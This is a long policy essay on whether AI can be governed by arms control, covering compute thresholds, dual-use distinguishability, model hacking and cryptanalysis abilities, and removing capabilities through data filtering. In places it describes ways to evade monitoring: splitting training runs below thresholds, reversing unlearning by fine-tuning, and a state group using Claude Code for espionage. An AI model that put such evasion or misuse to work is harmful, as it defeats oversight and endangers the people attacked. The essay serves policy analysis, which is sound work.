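| 50-fold (Ho's high end) | 4 × 10²² | 12 |

An intelligence agency has a reasonable chance of finding 7,500 chips in one place, but hardly any of finding 12. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies often keep their compute figures secret and only a few models can serve as data points. Other estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold with one method of averaging. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives about 2.1-fold and attributes 88 percent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training gets bigger.

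If that is right, a small secret team would benefit less from new methods than a large laboratory would, and the table overstates the danger from a dozen chips. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to about 10²³. Ho also credits better training data, some of which comes from larger models. A developer can save a great deal of compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, but only after someone has built the large one. A cap on the largest runs would therefore also slow some of the imitators, while a warning treaty would not, since it lets those runs continue.

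Meanwhile, the compute used for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After two years of such growth, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be only one twenty-fifth the size of the largest run at that time. Regulators would have many more models to examine, while some models with the abilities they originally worried about would fall below the threshold.

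The EU has met both problems. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier ability with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission still had not promised an update. If the United States and China had to renegotiate a treaty threshold, each would know which number suited its own companies.

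Developers may also learn to split a large training run among many small clusters, each below the size that triggers monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet companies to look for unusual data traffic. A skilled adversary might disguise the traffic, and stricter size limits would require inspecting many more buildings.

### Compute spent after training

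Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute when they run it, which leaves its training compute unchanged. They can let it reason for longer before answering, or have it try many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of writing a working exploit on each attempt, and a program can check automatically whether the exploit works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

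Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and answers to many military problems can't be checked automatically. But the gains from longer reasoning have been large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of findings, describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, on at least some benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

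Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, a search that costs $100,000 now would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years. For now, very large searches still need big clusters, which governments could monitor. But that would mean monitoring what people do with finished models, which is more intrusive than checking the size of a training run and reveals more secrets.

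### Small models and moving targets

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. Their best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian military runs specialised models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. It uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

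Software that searches for mobile missile launchers could be just as small. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, took a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, tens of millions of times less than 10²⁶. A model of this size would fall far below every threshold in current law, even if it helped to find a rival's whole missile force. A general-purpose model might improve the search by combining images with intercepted messages and old records, but a country with good satellites may not need one.

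Gupta and Reddie also argue that rules based on compute drift from security toward industrial policy. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips and models. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think such reversals were easy because the government had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so officials could argue about competitiveness without discussing any particular misuse. A definition would have made the reversals harder to justify, though a president who wanted the sales could probably have approved them anyway.

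They propose defining weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability. An AI system would count as weaponized if someone intentionally used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, if it had an "objective immediate capability" to do these things, or if it materially helped others to do them. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets. Independent testers would measure what systems can do on particular tasks, such as writing working exploits in a closed test network. If a dangerous ability appeared on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

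This definition suits a drone's targeting software much better than a general-purpose model. A model that can find unknown software flaws would count as weaponized even if a hospital used it only to patch its computers. Gupta and Reddie also extend "asymmetric advantage" to intelligence analysis and logistics, so most strong models might qualify. They concede that developers can tune their systems to the tests. Their definition deals with small models that compute thresholds miss, but it brings back the difficulties of listing capabilities.

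### A reason to look more closely

Defenders of thresholds can accept that compute is a poor measure of danger and still use it to decide which models to examine. The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way. Article 51 only presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. South Korea and the American states also use compute to decide who must assess risks or report accidents.

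Gupta and Reddie would allow such thresholds, since they do not claim that compute is irrelevant, and would keep adjusting them in response to tests. Daley likewise treats a large training run as a warning sign that is useful for now but will need replacing. This defence is convincing for general-purpose models as long as the strongest ones need large clusters. It does not cover small targeting systems, which need other rules.

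Warning could help arms-race stability in particular. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The new estimate showed that the supposed gap did not exist, but the United States still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. A Chinese or American planner who knew how many large training runs the other country was conducting would likewise have less reason to assume the worst.

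In a crisis, declaring a training run would tell a rival roughly when a powerful new model would be ready and might help the rival find the data centre training it. If the rival believed that the model would bring a lasting advantage, it would have about three months to sabotage or bomb the site, which is as easy to locate as a missile silo and much less well protected. If it believed that it could catch up within a year, the same declaration might calm it. The FLOP count would be the same in both cases, so an analyst could not tell from it alone whether the run is stabilizing, and would also need to know what the owner plans to do with the model, how well the rival's forces could survive, and what the rival's leaders believe about both.

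## The view that AI is not an object arms control can handle

No treaty could list everything an analyst would need to know to judge a single training run. Sceptics go further and doubt that AI is the kind of thing arms control can limit, though they disagree among themselves about what governments should do instead.

### Nothing for the inspector to see

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the case most bluntly. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. One model might write a legal brief in the morning, draft fraudulent emails at noon and help design a protein in the evening. An inspector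 who came at breakfast and again at midnight would find the same computers holding the same file. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the passage containing this argument, after one of them had worked out the ideas in conversation with it.)

Dodge and Hochberg think the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity. The United States and its allies control several of the scarcest, including the machines that print the finest circuits. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to withhold all of these from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with rented computing power and chips already sold abroad. They cite estimates that this hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave a quarter to a half of the advantage after a decade.

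They also expect that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and they follow the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that meaningful limits between real adversaries are politically impossible. If Gray was right, a treaty on missiles would fail too, so the peculiarities of AI hardly matter. The argument about inspectors is more specific to AI, and it would apply even if both governments sincerely wanted a limit.

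Some of the evidence Dodge and Hochberg cite counts against the export controls they recommend. To show how hard a treaty would be to enforce, they cite Singapore's February 2025 fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. But both examples show gaps in export controls. An exporter has to track chips without the buyer's help, whereas a treaty would at least oblige the buyer to open some of its records.

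### What electricity did for armies

Other sceptics share this premise but are much less alarmed. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare AI to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than to missiles. They thought armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers, and that talk of an arms race was overblown. Because AI has so many applications, some could improve stability while others undermined it.

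In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop the comparison with electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it kept improving, spread into almost every industry, and became far more valuable once people redesigned other things around it. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change military power through many small applications and through the productivity of the whole economy, and that the largest effects come late.

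French forces used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns electrically from a central position. Radar grew out of Heinrich Hertz's 1888 experiments but did not become important in war until the 1940s. Much of the delay was organizational. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

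Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether industry made the difference. The Russian army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and its electric mines were good. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. Germany took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's general backwardness could also explain these failures, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the boats depended on German engines, and a single case is not conclusive. But it makes it plausible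 that an army's success with a general-purpose technology depends on civilian industry.

An arms control conference in 1890 could not have limited military electricity without also limiting factories and street lamps. It also could not have learned much about electricity's effect on the danger of war by studying searchlights.

The electricity case suggests that Dodge and Hochberg are right to care about the industrial base, but if the military benefits of AI take decades to arrive, a lead of five or ten years in chips might run out first. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that the national security leaders they interviewed often called adoption by armed forces and other institutions the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation rather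 than on the technology.

Even if AI changes military power as a whole only gradually, it could quickly weaken strategic stability by making one kind of submarine easier to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 navies would then face sensors otherwise expected around 2130, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows a weakness in the comparison with electricity.

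### The dead zone

Governments have limited rockets, ships and nuclear reactors, although all of them are "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Sceptics often say that AI is dual-use, but this cannot fully explain why it would be harder to limit than those technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by rating each technology on two scales.

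Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military version needs its own production line, how its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to be highly integrated.

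When a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access to catch cheating. When it is highly integrated, inspections expose more secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments will tolerate less access. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the inspected country can tolerate enough access for inspectors to catch cheating. For a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, there may be no level of access that is both sufficient and tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

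They rated 24 weapons technologies by studying the history of each. Some technologies changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What governments managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements on three, with narrow bans or intrusive inspections |
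| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |

The best evidence comes from technologies whose suitability for arms control changed over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

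Satellites became harder to control by treaty as their uses grew. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, at a time when satellites had few uses and each side could identify the other's fairly well. Armies and companies then came to depend on satellites, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle harmless.

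Relations between the superpowers also changed in these years, and reconnaissance improved, so distinguishability and integration do not fully explain why arms control succeeded or failed. But in the late 1980s the same two governments failed to limit anti-satellite weapons while agreeing on detailed inspections for missiles, which is hard to explain by politics alone.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military model may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, but doing so could reveal how a country's other weapons and products work. The reasoning is persuasive, but the historical record behind it is thinner than the table suggests, with only five cases in the dead zone, including motor vehicles.

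The study also leaves out electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, the technologies most like AI, because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly rate all three as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits any of them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe decided against it because governments had little to gain from such limits in the first place, which is another possible reason for a technology to have no treaty. That decision was scrupulous, but it means the forecast about AI rests more on the theory's logic than on close precedents.

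Dodge and Hochberg blame the failure of the Treaty of Versailles on the victors' unwillingness to enforce it. The appendix adds that Allied inspectors had to deal with about 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. The inspectors had instructions to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant for war, but often they could not. One firm, Rheinmetall, disguised its artillery production as railway work.

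### A cartel to mark military AI

In their chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe give up on limiting AI itself and propose a remedy inspired by the missile silo. Generals moved missiles underground so they would survive an attack, and space agencies chose bigger rockets. Together, these decisions unintentionally made missiles easy to recognize. Vaynman and Volpe ask governments to make similar choices on purpose, so that weapons containing AI remain easy to tell from civilian products.

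A cartel of leading states and AI companies would set the standards. Military systems might carry a cryptographic identifier, run on special chips or stay on networks cut off from civilian ones. They might also have to keep records that let a person trace their decisions. Members would audit one another, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to obtain advanced military AI from it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, similarly requires buyers of civilian nuclear technology to accept safeguards.

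Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Certified timber, for example, sells for more. American chemical companies cooperated with the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Under the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments provide customs checks that traders could never organize themselves. Governments are also large customers for AI, so they can set conditions.

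The cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage. If the first country to build some future model could use it to eliminate its rivals, no member would risk trusting the others. The standards would also have to avoid exposing company secrets.

A more basic problem is that marks identify only the systems an army has declared, so an army could pass off a military system as civilian by leaving it unmarked. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which requires the access that governments in the dead zone refuse to give. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting safeguards. But Iran had to hide buildings full of centrifuges, and a copied model is much easier to conceal.

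Marks work best on objects with a visible exterior, like the bombers in START II. The cartel's standards might therefore suit AI built into a cruise missile or a drone, but they would do little about a general-purpose model that officers use for planning on ordinary computers.

### Where civilian and military models part ways

In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey, then at OpenAI, applies the idea of distinguishability to AI in more detail. Hickey divides a model's life into four stages and asks how well an outsider could tell a civilian project from a military one at each stage.

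| Stage | What an outsider might examine | How well it separates civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very poorly |
| Inputs | Training data | Poorly |
| Inputs | Compute | Poorly to moderately |
| Capabilities | What the trained model can do | Less well as models become more general and more expert in sensitive fields |
| Use cases | Software and the information around it | Moderately |
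| Use cases | Military hardware | Well |
| Deployment | How armies and companies put models to work | Better if armies use specialized models, worse if civilian advances carry over |

The inputs to AI reveal little about its purpose because they have so many uses. The same computing cluster can simulate the climate or a war. Hickey finds a partial exception in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. A collection of satellite pictures of missile launchers is much stronger evidence of its owner's purpose than a copy of the internet. But fine-tuning takes few resources, so a government could train a model openly for civilian use and adapt it later in private.

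Judging models by their capabilities becomes harder as they improve. A self-driving car's software can do harm only in a narrow field, but a model that plans well over long periods is useful to both companies and military planners with little modification. Foreign governments are also unsure what a model can do, particularly after secret fine-tuning.

Hardware offers the most promising way to tell stabilizing capabilities from destabilizing ones. Hickey describes the American navy's Aegis system as able to shoot down short- and medium-range missiles but poor at stopping longer-range ones. When the United States chose in 2009 to rely on it against Iran, Vladimir Putin welcomed the decision because the system posed little threat to Russia's own missiles. More general software could make the system's limits a weaker signal of its purpose if it learned to track long-range missiles too. Even then,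 the navy would probably have to change the interceptors, and other countries might notice.

For deployment, Hickey suggests a conversion rate, defined as the percentage improvement in military capabilities divided by the percentage improvement in civilian models that produced it. If a 10 percent civilian improvement yields a 1 percent military one, the rate is 0.1, and a rival can watch civilian progress without much alarm. At a rate near 1, civilian advances produce military advances of about the same size. Nobody has good units for either quantity, so the rate is more a way of thinking than a measurement. In 2024 Hickey judged it to be low because models were too unreliable for most military work.

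That judgment now looks wrong for cyber operations. In November 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its commercial programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about thirty organizations and broke into roughly four, without needing a military version of the tool. However, Anthropic could detect the campaign because it was running the model itself, which would not have been the case if the group had used a downloaded copy.

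Hickey concludes that governments would do better to limit weapons platforms than models, much as the INF Treaty limited missiles. Such limits could cover drones and missiles that use AI, but they would miss cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and military planning, where no special platform exists and general-purpose models are most useful.

### Agreements without an inventory

Even if nobody can count AI, governments can agree on how their forces behave, which is why CNAS proposes confidence-building measures. States could mark autonomous vehicles to show how much they do without human control, keep them out of agreed areas, or set rules for what they do near foreign forces. As with the proposed rules for drone boats, the other side could check compliance by watching. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest managing behaviour when a technology falls into the dead zone, though they concede that a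 victim may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

The record of such measures is mixed. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. A series of agreements between China and India about conduct on their Himalayan border did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020. But both sides mostly avoided firearms, as agreements of 1996 and 2005 required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this kept the death toll down. In cyberspace, where the major powers do not clearly share an interest in restraint, similar efforts have achieved little. The same may be true of many military uses of AI.

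The history does not support the claim that arms control proper always fails, which Dodge and Hochberg could still make after accepting all this. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the battleships of rival powers, and governments could check compliance without inspectors because heavy guns and armour were hard to disguise. But Vaynman and Volpe studied whether governments reached agreements and how they monitored them, not whether the agreements prevented wars. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, shortly before they would have mattered most, which fits Gray's view of arms control.

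Soviet conduct is a better test, because Dodge and Hochberg rely on it. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors. During the same years it continued a huge secret biological weapons programme, in violation of a convention that provided for no inspections. Political hostility alone would not explain why the government cheated on one agreement and not the other. The difference suggests that cheating depends a good deal on whether others can see it, which is not encouraging for a treaty on AI models.

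### Denial also needs a judgment

Dodge and Hochberg reject attempts to sort AI for a treaty, but their own approach also requires some sorting, because officials deciding what to withhold from China must judge which inputs matter most, how long they will matter and which foreign uses are dangerous. The policy concentrates on chips, so it relies on much of the same reasoning as compute thresholds. It also has some of the same weaknesses, since developers keep learning to do more with less compute.

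In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but doubt that anyone can withhold it for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, but AI has no equivalent input, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually. Export controls delay this, and a government then has to use the extra time well. Horowitz and Kahn would put more effort into technical standards and existing regulators, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that one dominant country could enforce rules on everyone else, citing DeepSeek's progress despite American chip controls.

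AI Frontiers does not dispute that a few years' delay could be valuable. A delay might let the United States protect its networks before a rival acquires a better tool for attacking them. But it might also frighten the rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly desperate. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, lies about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

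Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at any level of violence a rival might choose. A government that expects its rival to gain this ability may prefer to fight sooner, which is the pressure Schelling described in his idea of stability. American officials would therefore have to judge whether denying China chips makes a first strike more tempting, even if they never negotiate over AI.

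## Whether one capability can be separated from the rest of a model

Withholding chips from a rival slows both its medical research and its missile targeting. A more selective policy would restrict only the abilities that threaten stability, but it requires developers to be able to limit one ability in a model while the others keep improving. Export lists and company safety policies that name particular abilities also depend on this kind of separation. So far, the evidence that it is possible is discouraging for hacking and codebreaking and fairly encouraging for dangerous biology.

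### Exploits from a general-purpose model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and offered it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests. In one test, models tried to turn flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages into working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in a newer version. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred tries. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more cases it gained control of a processor register, which is a large step toward a working exploit.

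Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at patching flaws.

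A flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows why attack and repair are so hard to separate. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the thousand runs in which the model found it and several dozen other problems cost less than $20,000 in total. Computers number the data they exchange, and OpenBSD compared two such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. This works unless the numbers are about two billion apart, in which case the result is too large for the space set aside for it and its sign flips. Because of a second oversight, an attacker could send a number that far out of range. The program would then treat it as both below one limit and above a higher one, try to write to a memory address that did not exist, and crash. A programmer would need to understand the same things to fix the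 flaw, and computer science students learn most of them early on.

A follow-up, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports results on two harder tests from university researchers. ExploitBench divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 abilities and uses 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its choice through 21 of them, which no other model managed under the same conditions. On the other test, ExploitGym, it exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It improved on all three kinds of software in the test, including the core of the Linux operating system.

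Defenders often need only the early steps, since triggering a flaw is usually enough to convince the software's maintainers, while attackers need the later ones. A developer might therefore hope to build a model that can do only the early steps. Anthropic briefly seemed to have one in March 2026, when it described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But the next model closed most of that gap, apparently without anyone intending it, so the gap looks more like a stage of development than a point where a developer could choose to stop.

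### By-product or target?

There are reasons to doubt that the skill was just a by-product. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method well because there is a huge supply of free software to practise on and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Mythos Preview also improved much more at hacking than in most other fields, as one would expect if Anthropic had trained it on such tasks. This is speculation by outsiders, and Anthropic's statement contradicts it. But the statement only rules out training the skill "explicitly", and a company could train a model intensively to find and repair bugs without ever asking it to write an exploit.

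A modest general improvement can look like a large special one, so a big gain on one task does not show that the model improved at that task in particular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes ten steps and a patch takes two, and that every step must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will complete about 3 percent of exploits and 49 percent of patches. If general training raises its reliability to 95 percent a step, it will complete about 60 percent of exploits and 90 percent of patches. Its success rate rises about twentyfold for exploits and nearly doubles for patches, even though it improved equally at every step.

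If special practice did make the difference, developers could leave it out, and governments could in principle agree to ban it. But another developer could add it to an ordinary coding model fairly cheaply, because it requires little more than free software and a program that checks the results. Within about four months of Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test. Whether or not special practice made the difference, the skill develops from ordinary programming, which no government wants to ban.

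### Breaking codes and proving them safe

Attack and defence are even closer together in cryptography, because cryptographers come to trust a code largely by failing to break it.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. It was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

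HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, and Mythos Preview found the first one that could be used against HAWK. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had believed.

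Nobody was using HAWK yet, so finding the attack protected future users without exposing current ones. Anthropic connects the result to language models' recent success in research-level mathematics, including a resolution of the Jacobian conjecture by another of its models. Other models can also break codes. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. Five models each broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier codes and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength ones.

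In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal version of Claude had found about lattice cryptography. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two US standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack matters mainly in theory, because even against the standards' weakest settings it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. But *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, says that security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly with key length than cryptographers had thought. The panel also considers the supporting results meaningful evidence that codes based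 on less structured lattices will withstand quantum computers.

If a developer somehow removed a model's ability to attack lattice codes, the model would probably also lose its ability to produce results supporting their security. Cryptographers usually prove a code secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem they believe to be hard, so writing such a proof requires reasoning about what an attacker could do. The same skill could strengthen or weaken strategic stability, since a government could use it to protect its orders to missile submarines or to read a rival's.

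### What benchmark scores have in common

Statistics offer a broader way to ask whether abilities come as a package. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, researchers can look for a common factor, a single underlying quantity that would account for the pattern. In the simplest version, each model has some amount *g* of general ability, and

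score = loading × *g* + remainder,

where the loading shows how strongly a benchmark depends on general ability. The remainder covers luck and whatever is special to the subject. Suppose that scores are on a standard scale and two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9. If their remainders are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and general ability accounts for 81 percent of the variation in each. Only the other 19 percent leaves room for a model to be good at one subject and bad at the other.

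Language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed dozens of openly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single component, similar to a common factor, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three components accounted for about 97 percent. The second and third partly separated mathematics and programming from the rest.

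Other researchers have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one. In 2025, Epoch AI found a general component and a smaller one that it nicknamed "Claudiness", because Anthropic's models tended to be good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images. Developers' choices evidently have some effect on what a model is good at.

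These studies are weaker evidence against separation than they may seem, because they describe models whose makers were mostly trying to improve everything at once, with more text and more compute. Abilities that increase together may still be separable. Large cities have more dentists and more taxis than small towns, but a city could ban taxis and keep its dentists. Finding out whether an ability can be removed from a model requires trying to remove it.

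### Leaving out the biology

Researchers have tried to separate one capability from the rest of a model in two ways, mostly with biology and medicine. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses an ability. Data filtering removes the relevant texts before training begins, so that the model never gains the ability.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms common in writing about dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, which were between 8 and 9 percent of the total. A gentler version used a second program to keep the harmless ones for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

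They then tested the models on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Always picking the longest of four answers scored 46 percent on the standard test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess without reading them. On a harder version, in which the model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they showed no overall loss of general knowledge. Unlearning worked about as well until someone modified the models. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with nothing dangerous in it, quickly undid the unlearning but had no effect on the filtered models.

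The filtered models also resisted 305 million tokens of training on the biology they had missed, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could withstand. That is still only about 0.06 percent of the text used to train the models originally. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. Obtaining that data may be more difficult. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology texts and questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

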